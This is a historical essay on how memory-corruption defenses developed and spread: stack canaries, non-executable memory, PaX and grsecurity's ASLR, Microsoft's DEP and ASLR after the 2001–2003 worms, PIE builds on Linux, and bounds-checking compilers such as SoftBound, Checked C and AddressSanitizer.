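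Partial coverage was also useful immediately, because a Linux distribution could protect a program one year and its libraries the next, blocking some attacks at each step. De Raadt argued that such defenses must be "automatic and always on" and add very little overhead, because 90 to 99 percent of people never change a default policy. By that standard, a canary with known weaknesses on every machine was more valuable than a complete defense that only experts would turn on.

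The low overhead depended on leaving many functions unprotected, and the selection rules skipped some where a check would have been useful. In *GS cookie protection effectiveness and limitations*, Burrell (2009) acknowledged that this happened to some functions at Microsoft only because of the compiler's defaults. The ordinary option in gcc protected only functions with a character array of at least 8 bytes. The alternative protected every function, and Google's Chrome OS team used it for a long time even though it made programs slower.

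Han Shen of that team wrote a compromise, the "strong" option. It adds a canary to any function that contains an array of any type or length, or that uses the address of a local variable in an assignment or a call. Cowan and colleagues had proposed much the same rule in 1998, observing that a function needs no canary if it never takes the address of a stack variable. The strong option would have covered the FreeBSD routine that Carlini and colleagues exploited in 2026, whose buffer was an integer array.

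Kees Cook compared the ordinary and strong options on the Linux kernel in *-fstack-protector-strong* (2014). The ordinary option protected 1,015 of 36,110 functions, or 2.81 percent, and made the code 0.33 percent larger. The strong option protected 7,401, or 20.5 percent, and made it 2.24 percent larger. Chrome OS was already using Shen's patch in September 2012, when Cook asked GCC's developers in *status of -fstack-protector-strong?* (2012) what they still needed before they would accept it. The patch was released in GCC 4.9 in 2014. Cook added support for the strong option to Linux 3.14, but the kernel still had stack protection off by default (Edge 2014, *"Strong" stack protection for GCC*).

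## 1997 to 2017: PaX, grsecurity and hardening from outside the universities

Canaries came from a university group and reached users through compilers. Independent programmers developed two other defenses against the same attacks, non-executable memory and address-space layout randomization, on ordinary PCs. They worked mostly in their spare time and changed the Linux kernel instead of the compiler.

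### Solar Designer's patch

In April 1997, eight months before Cowan announced StackGuard, a programmer known as Solar Designer posted a patch to Bugtraq that stopped Linux programs from running code on the stack. PC processors of the time could not mark individual pages of memory as non-executable. They did support segments, which are ranges of addresses with an upper limit, and could not run instructions beyond the limit of the code segment. Linux let both the code segment and the data segment cover a program's full 3 GB of address space. *Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec permission* (Solar Designer, 1997) cut the code segment to 2.75 GB by replacing three lines of the kernel with four. The stack lay above the new limit but still within the data segment, so a program could read and write it but crashed if it jumped there.

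Cowan and colleagues noted in the *Non-Executable Stack* section of their StackGuard paper that the patch slowed nothing down and required no recompiling, though users had to run a specially patched kernel. It was also incomplete, as Solar Designer said from the start, because the rest of a program's data stayed executable and an attacker might not need to inject code at all. In August, Solar Designer's *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997) included working exploits that overwrote the return address with the address of a C library function that runs shell commands. The post also contained a partial fix, which loaded libraries at addresses containing a zero byte. Like the zero in a terminator canary, this byte cut most overflows short, so the attacker could no longer place the function's arguments after its address.

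Kernel developers did not want the patch. Miller (1997), in *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*, warned that such a change would break fast Lisp interpreters and the way Linux returned from signals. Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into Linux, objected to the whole idea. According to a reply in *suid procs exec'd with bad 0,1,2 fds* (1998), he thought it blocked specific attacks whose causes programmers should have fixed in the vulnerable program, and added "nada, zero, zilch" in real security. In the same thread, Lichtenwalder (1998) quotes Jon Lewis's answer that the patched kernel logged each blocked attack, so administrators learned about new bugs without losing control of their machines.

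Torvalds was right that attackers would adapt, since Solar Designer had already shown how they could. But that method required the attacker to know where the library was in memory. Solar Designer (1997), in *Non-executable stack patch*, had pointed out that a malicious web page might have to guess the victim's library version, and that a user whose browser crashed after a wrong guess was unlikely to return.

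### PaX and the missing permission

In 2000, a programmer known as PaX Team began a more thorough project, PaX. It was meant to make all data memory non-executable, page by page, on processors that had no per-page execute permission.

Its first method, PAGEEXEC, relied on a quirk of the hardware. A processor translates each address a program uses into a physical one by consulting page tables, and it caches recent translations. From the Pentium on, Intel's processors kept one cache for instructions and another for data. The PaX documentation describes how the kernel could exploit this:

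1. PaX marks each data page as accessible only to the kernel. When the program first touches the page, the processor raises a fault and hands control to the kernel.
2. The kernel compares the address that caused the fault with the address of the current instruction. If they are the same, the program was trying to run code from the page, and the kernel ends it.
3. If they differ, the program was only reading or writing. The kernel opens the page for a moment, reads from it so that the processor stores the translation in its data cache, and closes the page again.
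4. Further reads and writes use the cached translation at full speed. An attempt to run code from the page uses the other cache, finds nothing there and causes a fault.

These faults slowed programs down, and on early kernels, compiling Linux on a Pentium III took 30 to 40 percent longer with PAGEEXEC. A second method, SEGMEXEC, split a program's 3 GB address space into a lower half for data and an upper half for code, with executable pages appearing in both. According to the Ubuntu Wiki, SEGMEXEC had an overhead of only about 0.7 percent, but it left programs with half the address space.

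PaX also prevented programs from making a writable page executable later, because an attacker could otherwise write code to the page and then make it executable. This broke programs that generate code as they run, so PaX let administrators exempt individual programs.

In 2003 Ingo Molnar of Red Hat announced a simpler alternative, Exec Shield. Like Solar Designer's patch, it used the limit of the code segment, but it adjusted the limit for each program. Only data above the program's highest executable page became non-executable. The method reached Ubuntu in 2009. Brad Spengler, who distributed PaX as part of a larger patch, commented on Kees Cook's blog (kees 2009) that an attacker could repeat the exploit until the layout was favorable. Cook replied that the method was better than nothing, but that everyone should preferably use 64-bit systems, whose processors had a real no-execute bit.

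### Randomizing the layout

Non-executable memory did not stop attackers from reusing code already in memory. In 2001 PaX added ASLR, which shifted three areas of memory by separate random amounts each time a program started. On 32-bit Intel processors, the area holding the program and its main heap got 16 random bits, the libraries got 16 and the stack got 24.

PaX randomized only 16 bits of a library's address because the hardware used 32-bit addresses. The kernel could not change the lowest 12 bits, which give a position within a page, and PaX left the highest 4 alone so that programs could still find room for large blocks of memory.

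The PaX Team largely foresaw how attackers would respond. Each area of memory moved as a block, so one leaked address revealed the location of everything in it. The team conceded in its documentation that a bug that leaked addresses would make code reuse fully reliable again. An attacker could also fill memory with copies of the input so that a rough guess was enough. But canceling all of the stack's randomness this way would take 256 MB of input, and a stack usually could not grow beyond 8 MB.

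The same document contains a good answer to objections like Torvalds's. Blocking injected code looks pointless if attackers can still reuse existing code, and obstructing code reuse looks pointless if they can still inject code. A system that does both takes away both easy options, so critics who judge each defense separately will wrongly reject both.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose an attacker needs the address of one library function and has no information leak that reveals it. With 16 random bits, the library can be at any of 2^16, or 65,536, equally likely positions, and a wrong guess normally crashes the program. If the program restarts with the same layout, the attacker can rule out each position after trying it, so the search takes (65,536 + 1) / 2, or about 32,768, tries on average. If the layout changes after each crash, the attacker can't rule anything out. Each try then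 has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, and the search takes 65,536 tries on average.

The PaX project calculated that with N random bits, an attacker's chance of success within x tries is x / 2^N if the memory layout stays fixed and 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x if it changes after every try. With 16 random bits, 65,536 tries are certain to succeed against a fixed layout and have a 63 percent chance against a changing one. Constant re-randomization only doubles the attacker's work on average, the same as adding one random bit.

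Many servers have a fixed memory layout that nobody intended. The Apache web server handles connections with child processes copied from a parent, so each child has the parent's layout. When a child crashes, the parent makes another with the same layout.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues used this to defeat PaX. Apache had no known overflow at the time, so they added one with a 64-byte buffer, modeled on a real bug in an Oracle module. Each probe overwrote the return address with a guess at the location of `usleep`, the library function that pauses a program. A wrong guess crashed the child process and closed the connection at once, while a correct one made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attacker could then calculate where every other library function was, and use a second overflow to call the one that runs shell commands.

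Earlier attacks of this kind also needed a stack address, which would have meant guessing 40 bits at once or 25 in two stages. Shacham and colleagues avoided this by using a pointer that Apache itself had left on the stack. In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range from 29 to 810. At that average pace, a search against a fixed layout would take:

| Random bits | Average tries, fixed layout | Average tries, changing layout | Average time, fixed layout |
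|---|---|---|---|
| 16, as in PaX on 32-bit processors | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20, the most that 32-bit Linux could easily allow | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 58 minutes |
| 40, a low estimate for 64-bit processors | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

PaX's documentation recommended a separate program to watch for crashes and react to them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help. If the watcher shut down the server, anyone who knew of a bug that crashed it could take a company offline, and they cited an estimate that an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000. If the watcher reacted only when there were ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine attempts a minute and still succeed in two and a half days on average.

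Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, randomization like PaX's only slowed worms a little. This is convincing for servers that restart indefinitely but too strong in general, because a browser gives an attacker far fewer tries, for the reason Solar Designer had given in 1997. They also acknowledged that a defense such as StackGuard would have stopped their overflow. The PaX Team, posting as pageexec (2004) in *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, found "some glaring mistakes" in Shacham and colleagues' paper but recommended it as a good overview. Both sides expected randomization to work much better on 64-bit processors, where guessing is hopeless and an attacker normally needs an information leak.

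### Similar ideas in universities

Academics had thought of randomization before PaX. Shacham and colleagues describe a 1993 system by Yarvin and colleagues that hid buffers at random addresses. Its designers found that 32-bit addresses were too easy to guess, but that 64-bit addresses were secure enough if wrong guesses carried a time penalty. In 1997 Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley drew on biological diversity to propose making every computer's software slightly different, so that one exploit would not work everywhere.

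The closest academic counterpart to PaX came in 2003, two years after PaX's ASLR. Bhatkar, DuVarney and Sekar described a tool to randomize the stack, heap and code and add random padding inside them. It made these changes when someone built or relinked a program, so the layout stayed the same until the next rebuild, and each rebuild interfered with security tools that check files for unexpected changes. According to Shacham and colleagues, the released version randomized only the starting addresses of libraries, so it was no harder to attack than PaX.

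The academic designs were in some ways more ambitious, but PaX was a kernel patch that people could install. It randomized a program's memory layout each time the program started, and its developer kept the patch working as Linux changed. OpenBSD and Microsoft later included similar defenses in their own systems.

### Why the patches stayed outside Linux

Spengler started grsecurity in 2001, which combined PaX with other protections for Linux. Few of these protections entered the main kernel over the next 14 years, although users could download the patches for free.

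The dispute became very public in June 2017, when a developer asked how grsecurity handled a newly publicized attack on the stack. In *mm*, a thread on the kernel's memory management, Torvalds (2017) replied that the patches were "pure garbage" and that grsecurity's developers did not care what they broke. Two days later, in *More CONFIG_VMAP_STACK vulnerabilities, refcount_t UAF, and an ignored Secure Boot bypass*, Torvalds (2017) gave more practical reasons. He said that Spengler had not split the work into separate patches with explanations, had made no effort to suit the main kernel, and objected when others tried, and that rewriting a feature from scratch was less work than extracting it. Spengler (2017) answered in the same thread that Torvalds was calling the work garbage because its developers would not do exactly what he wanted for free.

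*It looks like there will be no more public versions of PaX* (PaX Team, 2017) gave the fullest account of the developers' side. The PaX Team wrote that preparing the code for the main kernel would take thousands of hours, too much to expect of people working in their free time. They said they had asked the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a Linux Foundation fund, in 2015 whether it would pay for that much work, and received no answer. Cook remembered things differently and wrote that grsecurity had briefly accepted payment to move one component into Linux. The PaX Team replied that the person paid, Emese Revfy, was not a developer of either project.

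The two sides disagreed about the offers, but they agreed that converting PaX was a large job. gcc's developers had faced a similar problem with ProPolice until Henderson rewrote it. PaX was much larger and touched many parts of the kernel, so a single rewrite could not solve the problem.

### The patches close and the kernel project begins

In August 2015 grsecurity limited its stable patches to paying sponsors. The PaX Team blamed companies that had violated the project's copyright and trademark. Test patches for the newest kernels remained public until April 26, 2017, when grsecurity's *Passing the Baton* (2017) announced that those for Linux 4.9 would be the last. The developers said they wanted to concentrate on defenses against data-only attacks. The next day, *End of official PaX and grsecurity support in Arch Linux* (Micay, 2017) told users that the distribution could no longer support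 the patches.

By then a replacement effort was under way. On November 5, 2015, in *Kernel Self Protection Project*, Cook (2015) began organizing people to bring such defenses into Linux. Most of the defenses already existed in PaX and grsecurity. Cook, who worked at Google, had just argued to other kernel developers that security meant more than fixing bugs. The project took the features one at a time. Within days Cook asked for volunteers to extract PAX_USERCOPY, which checks that a copy between the kernel and a program stays inside the intended kernel object.

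USERCOPY shows how a feature could weaken as it was moved into the mainline kernel. According to the PaX Team, the kernel's memory maintainers insisted on checking copies against the space reserved for an object instead of its exact size. That space can include padding that still holds old data, which an attacker could leak with an oversized copy. The PaX Team also blamed Cook for copying the code from one kernel version to another without allowing for a change in memory layout. The PaX Team was an angry rival, but its complaints are specific and concern a real difficulty, since someone who moves a defense without its designer's help may not know which details it depends on.

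In another case, the kernel's developers removed the code that a PaX check guarded against. PaX's STACKLEAK erased the kernel's stack before returning to a program, and it also checked that no variable-length array was large enough to overrun the stack. The Linux news site LWN reported that Torvalds disliked this check. Alexander Popov, who brought STACKLEAK into Linux, later confirmed in a comment on LWN that the check was never merged, because the developers had decided to remove all such arrays from the kernel. Many contributors helped to replace the several hundred arrays. The maintainer of an outside patch could hardly have done this, since they would have had to redo the edits for every new release.

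Being in the main kernel also brought more testing. After Cook copied PaX's protection for reference counters, which track how many users an object has, to a newer kernel, Jann Horn found a bug in PaX's code that could crash the kernel. The PaX Team admitted it had made a last-minute change without testing it. But the extra reviewers did not always catch mistakes, and the PaX Team listed vulnerabilities that the kernel's own versions of various protections had introduced.

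Moving defenses into the main kernel helped most by making them available to more people. Users of grsecurity had to find a patch, build a kernel and stay on supported versions, and after 2017 they also had to pay. Every distribution and phone maker can use a feature in the main kernel, though someone may still have to switch it on.

Hardening changes still reach Linux piecemeal. Torvalds's kernel tree received batches of them from Cook for Linux 7.0 in February 2026 and Linux 7.1 in April (pr-tracker-bot, *hardening updates for v7.0-rc1*, 2026, and a second thread for v7.1-rc1, 2026). LWN's *Weekly Edition for February 12, 2026* (2026) reported on Cook's work to add control-flow integrity for kernels compiled with GCC. Grsecurity was already offering its customers RAP, its own defense against code reuse, when it stopped releasing its patches publicly in 2017.

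## 2001 to 2017: worms and the move to protection by default

PaX protected only people willing to patch and build their own kernels, whereas Microsoft could protect hundreds of millions of PCs at once by changing a setting in an update. Microsoft began doing this after several worms struck its customers between 2001 and 2003.

### Four worms

Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server. On July 19, 2001, it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) found in *Code-Red* that most victims were home users and small businesses, and estimated the damage at more than $2.6 billion, including damage from later strains. Microsoft had released a patch on June 26, 16 days before the worm first appeared, according to another version of *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and claffy.

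Nimda followed in September and also attacked IIS, but it did not depend on a memory error. In *Memory Corruption Mitigations and Their Implementation Progress in Third-Party Windows Applications*, Cevik (2012) reports that the two worms took down the networks of many companies and public bodies and some organizations disconnected theirs as a precaution.

On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database server, six months after the company had released a patch. The worm fit in a single network packet of 404 bytes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 computers, including more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. Its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call center. Many sites blocked the packets within an hour, but by then the worm had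 reached almost every computer it could infect. No administrator could have reacted in time, so only a defense already running could have helped.

Blaster, which appeared on August 11, 2003, attacked Windows 2000 and Windows XP themselves. Microsoft had released a patch 26 days earlier. *Win32/Blaster*, a Microsoft paper by Braverman, states that Blaster reached more computers than any earlier malicious software.

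### The memo and the halt in development

On January 15, 2002, between the Nimda and Slammer worms, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* reprinted in full. Gates made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and told employees to choose security whenever it competed with new features. He also said products should "emphasize security right out of the box". In February, 7,000 programmers stopped development work for security training, according to USENIX's slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, which cites the New York Times.

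Microsoft then held "security pushes", in which teams searched existing products for bugs and removed features that exposed users to attack. Cevik describes how the company turned the lessons into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, which adds security work to every phase of a project. Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP* reports that Microsoft has required its teams to follow it since 2004. The procedure mattered for adoption because it let the company require particular compiler settings in all its products, whatever individual teams preferred.

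### Service Pack 2 and the no-execute bit

Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in August 2004, was the first big result for ordinary users. It improved XP's firewall, which most people had never switched on, and turned it on by default. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft manager credited the hardening of Service Pack 2 for the low rate of Blaster infections on computers that had it. That low rate is weak evidence that the hardening worked, because the service pack also patched the flaw that Blaster used.

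Service Pack 2 also introduced DEP, which used a no-execute bit that earlier PC processors had lacked. AMD had added the bit to its processors first, and Intel followed. It is the last bit in a page's 64-bit page-table entry. If the operating system sets it to 1, the processor will not run code from that page.

Older 32-bit entries had no room for the bit, so 32-bit Windows had to switch the processor to a mode with longer entries. This switch caused most of the trouble with drivers, the programs that control devices. Andersen and Abella (2004) warned in *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to the service pack that some drivers would not load or would make the system unstable, and reported that some test computers had failed to start. To limit the damage, Microsoft made Windows ignore any physical memory above 4 GB. DEP itself could also crash programs that generated code as they ran, unless they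 explicitly asked for executable memory.

Microsoft therefore offered four settings:

| Setting | Programs that DEP protects | Default on |
|---|---|---|
| OptIn | Windows system programs and any others that request it | Windows XP SP2, Vista and 7 |
| OptOut | All except those on a list of exceptions | Windows Server 2003 SP1 and 2008 |
| AlwaysOn | All, with no exceptions | None of these |
| AlwaysOff | None | None of these |

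On a home PC, DEP protected Windows itself but almost nothing else, so faults in other programs could go unnoticed for years. Microsoft's *Is DEP on or off on Windows XP Service Pack 2?* describes a company whose add-on for Windows crashed because it used an old programming library that was incompatible with DEP. The company's main program used the same library but ran normally because DEP did not apply to it.

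### Why Vista's ASLR was optional

Microsoft added ASLR to Windows Vista in 2007, six years after PaX. The obstacle was again old software. A Windows program file specifies the address where it should be loaded. To load it anywhere else, Windows needs a list of the places in the file that contain addresses, and developers routinely left this list out of their main programs. Some programs also relied on their code always being in the same place. Vista therefore moved a program or library only if its developer had set a flag in the file, using an option of the linker, the tool that assembles the finished program.

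The randomization was also modest. Cevik gives 8 random bits for the address of a program or library, or 256 possible positions, and Windows chose a new one only when the computer restarted. A larger weakness was that a single library without the flag could give an attacker code at a known address. Firefox 3.6.3 had ten such libraries in 2010, all set to load at the same address, and one of them always loaded there. Readers discussed the problem in the comments on Krebs on Security's *Top Apps Largely Forgo Windows Security Protections* (2010), and one pointed to fixes Mozilla had added the night before.

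### How many developers opted in

*Third-Party Windows Apps Not Using Microsoft Security Features, Researchers Find* (Prince, 2010) describes a study of 16 popular Windows applications by the security firm Secunia. Half of them, including Java, QuickTime and OpenOffice.org, used neither DEP nor ASLR. Secunia considered both "usually trivial to implement" (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Secunia Survey of DEP and ASLR*, 2010) and blamed oversight and confusion. On Vista, for example, a program could request DEP with a linker flag, but on XP it also had to call a Windows function. Firefox set the flag in June 2008 and added the call in July 2009, so its XP users went without the protection for another year. Secunia's Thomas Kristensen later told Dark Reading that some developers left DEP off deliberately, because it can crash a program that has bugs and they preferred the appearance of stability.

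Microsoft surveyed 41 popular applications in 2011 and found that 71 percent fully used DEP but only 34 percent fully used ASLR, as Dark Reading's *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks* reports. Another 46 percent used ASLR for some of their files. All the browsers in the survey fully used ASLR, but only 30 percent of browser plug-ins did, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP*. A plug-in runs inside the browser, so one that loaded at fixed addresses could undo the browser's protection.

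Cevik's survey in 2012 covered 45 applications and 7,049 files, and is the most useful of the three because it compares protections that developers got in different ways:

| Protection | What the developer had to do | Adoption in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Nothing, on by default in the compiler | 93% of files checked |
| Check that an error handler is registered (SafeSEH) | Nothing, on by default in the linker | 91% of files checked |
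| ASLR | Set a linker option, later on by default | 76% of files |
| DEP | Set a linker option, later on by default, or call a function | 65% of main programs |
| Stopping the program when its heap is corrupt | Call a function | 126 of 4,895 files |
| Check of the whole chain of error handlers (SEHOP) | Change the Windows registry | 2 of 45 applications |

Age partly explains this pattern, because Microsoft introduced the last two protections only in 2008. One result seems to contradict the pattern. Cevik was surprised that about 77 percent of files used a protection for stored pointers that required extra function calls. The figure was probably so high because Microsoft's standard C library made those calls itself, so most developers got the protection without knowing it.

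The share of protected files also made applications look safer than they were. Only four of the 45 applications had ASLR in every file. About three quarters contained files from more than one company, so a developer who wanted to protect every file often had to persuade a supplier to rebuild a library.

Microsoft eventually provided ways to overrule developers. A registry setting called Force ASLR moved libraries that lacked the flag, and a free tool, the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit, added protections to existing programs without recompiling them. But an administrator had to turn these on. Windows applied DEP to 64-bit programs automatically. Developers had to recompile their software for 64-bit Windows anyway, so there were no old 64-bit programs to break.

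### What the worms changed

Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes Gates's memo to Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU, an e-mail worm from 2000. The memo does mention the previous year's viruses, but people at Microsoft were also pressing for the same change. Michael Howard wrote *Writing Secure Code* with David LeBlanc. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), he recalls giving Gates a copy in December 2001, after a two-hour meeting about vulnerabilities. A few days after Gates praised the book, another executive, Craig Mundie, proposed that the company focus on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. The worms probably made Gates more receptive to these arguments.

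Neither the worms nor the memo produced the techniques. StackGuard, Solar Designer's patch and PaX all came before Code Red. Microsoft released its first compiler with /GS only a month after the memo, too soon for the memo to have prompted the work. Slammer and Blaster came later still, so they could only have influenced later work. Braverman writes that Microsoft invested in preventing the kind of flaw that Blaster exploited.

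The biggest change was in how much disruption Microsoft would accept. It released Service Pack 2 knowing that DEP would break some drivers and programs, which would have been hard to justify to customers before Blaster. Even so, it left DEP off for most applications, and Vista's optional ASLR arrived more than three years after the last of the four worms.

### Position-independent executables on Linux

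Linux distributions faced a similar choice, but no comparable worm forced it. To randomize the memory addresses of main programs as well as libraries, they had to build the programs as position-independent executables (PIE). Payer noted in the 2012 report *Too much PIE is bad for performance* that Ubuntu 11.10 built only 27 programs this way because PIE made programs slower.

The slowdown came from the design of 32-bit PC processors. A program at a fixed address can contain the exact addresses of its variables, but a PIE has to calculate them from its current position. Because 32-bit x86 instructions cannot refer to data by its distance from the instruction, the compiled code keeps a base address in a register, one of the processor's few fast storage slots. Only six or seven registers were available for a program's values, so losing one meant moving data to and from memory more often. 64-bit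 x86 processors have 16 registers and can address data relative to the current instruction, so a PIE no longer needs to reserve a register for a base address.

Payer measured the difference with a standard set of benchmarks that keep the processor busy. Linux developers later tested a compiler and the kernel itself:

| Program | Processor mode | Slowdown as PIE |
|---|---|---|
| 19 benchmarks, average | 32-bit | 10.1% |
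| Chess program, the worst result | 32-bit | 25.9% |
| Fluid simulation, the best result | 32-bit | 0.3% |
| Benchmarks with small test inputs, average | 64-bit | 3.6% |
| Building GCC with a PIE compiler, 2015 | 64-bit | 2.1% |
| Linux kernel, 2026 | 64-bit | None found |

Payer called the 64-bit test quick, so its result is only a rough comparison. The GCC figure came from a January 2015 debate among Fedora developers about building every package as PIE. In a message quoted by Jelinek (2015) in *F22 System Wide Change*, Miloslav Trmač was convinced that 64-bit programs should be PIE by default. For 32-bit programs, Trmač wavered between thinking the overhead too high and thinking that 32-bit computers no longer mattered enough to justify a separate rule. Jelinek answered that PIE had overhead on 64-bit systems too and supplied the GCC measurement. Trmač (2015) replied in *F22 System Wide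 Change* that GCC was probably the first significant example of a program that PIE really slowed down.

Android had already gone further. It added support for PIE in version 4.1 in 2012, and from version 5.0 in 2014 it would not run main programs built any other way. Fedora made PIE the default for all packages in version 23 in 2015, Ubuntu for 64-bit PCs in version 16.10 in 2016, and Debian in version 9 in 2017. flameeyes.blog's *The PIE is not exactly a lie…* (2009) noted in a September 2017 update that Arch Linux, and probably most other distributions that ship compiled programs, now built everything as PIE.

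This is about as close to a natural experiment as the history of these defenses offers, since the protection was the same on both kinds of processor and only the overhead differed. It is good evidence that overhead kept PIE from becoming the default on 32-bit PCs. Overhead explains the timing of the change less well, because 64-bit PC processors had been on sale since 2003 and distributions waited another decade or more. During that time, 32-bit PCs became rare and Android showed that an entire system could require PIE.

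The kernel is still not built as PIE on x86 processors. Patches quoted by hpa (2026) would change that, making its code 0.2 to 0.5 percent larger. They are also intended as a step toward finer randomization, which earlier attempts had tied too closely to the peculiarities of x86.

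## 1997 to 2026: safe dialects of C and bounds-checking compilers

Most Linux distributions did not build 32-bit programs as PIE because doing so slowed them by about 10 percent on average. Compilers designed to make C itself safe could stop data-only attacks and information leaks as well as control-flow hijacking, but even the faster ones made programs run about 60 percent longer. Szekeres and colleagues observed in 2013 that defenses with an overhead above roughly 10 percent tended not to be widely adopted, and none of the bounds-checking compilers in their comparison had been.

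### Bounds for each object

A C pointer is only an address, so a compiler that adds bounds checks has to record the bounds somewhere else. In 1997 Richard Jones and Paul Kelly published a patch for GCC that kept a table of every object in memory. Whenever a program calculated a new pointer from an old one, the added code looked up the old pointer's object and checked that the new address was still inside it.

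The check had to happen when the program calculated the pointer, because once a pointer has moved into a neighboring object, the table lists the neighbor's bounds for that address and an access looks legal. But C programs often move a pointer just past the end of an array when a loop finishes, without using it again. Jones and Kelly allowed for this by adding a spare byte to each object, though a pointer that harmlessly went further still set off a false alarm. Programs ran 11 to 12 times slower with these checks. A later system, CRED, fixed the false alarms. It also reduced the slowdown to about a factor of two by checking only character arrays.

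Baggy Bounds Checking made the lookup much faster by wasting some memory. It rounds the size of every object up to a power of two and places the object at a multiple of that size. A 100-byte object, for example, gets 128 bytes, perhaps starting at address 4096. Because 128 is 2^7, all the addresses in that block are the same except for their last seven bits. The compiler needs to record only the number 7, and the check tests whether a calculation has changed any higher bit. An overflow can still run into the 28 spare bytes, but they hold no other data. On a standard set of benchmarks, the average overhead was 60 percent and the worst was 127 percent.

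Checks based on whole objects also miss overflows within an object. If a structure contains a 64-byte name followed by a flag that marks administrators, an overflow from the name into the flag stays inside the structure. The compiler cannot simply forbid pointers from crossing between fields, because C lets a program move a pointer through a whole structure, for example to fill it with zeros.

### Bounds for each pointer

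CCured and the C dialect Cyclone attached the bounds to the pointer instead. Such a "fat" pointer holds an address and the limits of the memory it may access, so it takes up more space than an ordinary pointer. The program always has the right bounds, but the layout of every structure that contains a pointer changes, so existing libraries can no longer read those structures. Programmers also had to annotate their source code. Szekeres and colleagues judged both systems impractical for large code bases.

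SoftBound left pointers at their normal size and put their bounds in a separate table, indexed by the address where each pointer is stored. Added instructions copy a pointer's bounds whenever the program copies the pointer, and check every access through it. SoftBound's developers formally proved that it catches all spatial errors if it protects every part of the program. Its overhead averaged 67 percent, with a maximum of 150 percent.

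An extension called CETS detects temporal errors. It gives each object a unique number and keeps a list of the numbers still in use. Freeing an object cancels its number, which invalidates every remaining pointer to it at once, much as deleting a segment did on IBM's System/38. Together, SoftBound and CETS provide full memory safety at an average overhead of 116 percent.

### How a correct program crashes

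SoftBound's separate table caused trouble when only part of a program used it. Suppose a protected program calls `grow`, a function in an unprotected library that moves data to a larger block of memory:

```c
char *buf = malloc(16);
grow(&buf, 64);
buf[20] = 'x';
```

The library allocates 64 bytes, copies the old contents, frees the old block and stores the new address in `buf`. An ordinary compiler built the library, so the library's code doesn't update the table.

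| After this line | Address in `buf` | Bounds in the table |
|---|---|---|
| `malloc` | 1000 | 1000 to 1015 |
| `grow` | 5000 | 1000 to 1015 |
| `buf[20] = 'x'` | 5000 | 1000 to 1015, so the check rejects address 5020 |

The program stops when it writes to byte 20 of a 64-byte block, even though that write is legal. An object table would avoid this false positive by intercepting the library's calls to `malloc` and `free`. Fat pointers would cause a more basic problem, because the program and library would use different sizes for `buf`.

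Compatibility problems like this could block a defense even when it was fairly fast. Write Integrity Testing did not check reads, and it let each write instruction change only the objects that an analysis of the program had linked to it. Its average overhead was 10 percent, but nobody deployed it. Szekeres and colleagues blamed the need to analyze the whole program at once and the false alarms that unprotected libraries caused.

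Other researchers suggested running complete bounds checkers in a mode that checked only writes, which often at least halved the overhead because programs read memory far more often than they write to it. *Not Quite Write* (Jacobs and Volckaert, 2024) showed that this mode can let attackers corrupt memory, not just leak information as was usually assumed. If a program loads a pointer from an attacker-controlled position in an array and then writes through it, the unchecked read can fetch a different pointer from elsewhere in memory. That pointer is valid and has correct bounds, so the write passes its check and changes an object the attacker selected. Jacobs and Volckaert carried out this attack on a program protected by SoftBound's write-only mode, and found that popular C and C++ projects on GitHub readily met the conditions for such attacks.

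### Checked C

Microsoft designed Checked C, an extension of C that it made public in 2016, to avoid the compatibility problem. A programmer could convert a program a little at a time by replacing ordinary pointers with checked ones and declaring their bounds. In `greet`, the declaration would state that `input` points to `length` characters. The compiler could then calculate the bounds from a variable already in the program, so it needed neither a table nor larger pointers, and the converted code worked with old libraries.

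In 2018 Archibald Elliott and colleagues reported that Checked C had an average overhead of 8.6 percent on small benchmark programs, far lower than SoftBound's and low enough for many uses. But they had changed about 17.5 percent of the programs' lines, and a company with millions of lines of C would have had to pay programmers to convert them. The checks also did not cover temporal errors. Microsoft later stopped developing Checked C, and it never became part of the main version of the Clang compiler.

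### The parts that reached everyday use

AddressSanitizer, a Google tool included in both GCC and Clang, succeeded by protecting programs only during testing. It keeps a compressed map of memory that marks recently freed blocks and the gaps between objects as forbidden. The compiler adds code that checks this map before each memory access. Szekeres and colleagues report a slowdown of 73 percent, compared with a factor of 10 for Valgrind's Memcheck, which translates a program's instructions while it runs.

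AddressSanitizer does not record which object each pointer belongs to, so it misses a bad access that lands inside another live object or in freed memory that the program has since reused. These gaps matter less in testing than in defending against attacks, because a test only has to trigger the bug in a way the tool can detect. Testers can also tolerate a slowdown that customers would not, and they can rebuild everything with the same compiler.

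A version for Arm processors, HWASan, gives each 16-byte piece of memory an 8-bit tag and puts a matching tag in the unused top bits of any pointer to it. A bad access escapes detection if the two tags happen to match, a 1 in 256 chance. According to *MallocSan* (2026), a paper on finding memory errors in closed-source programs, HWASan makes software about twice as slow.

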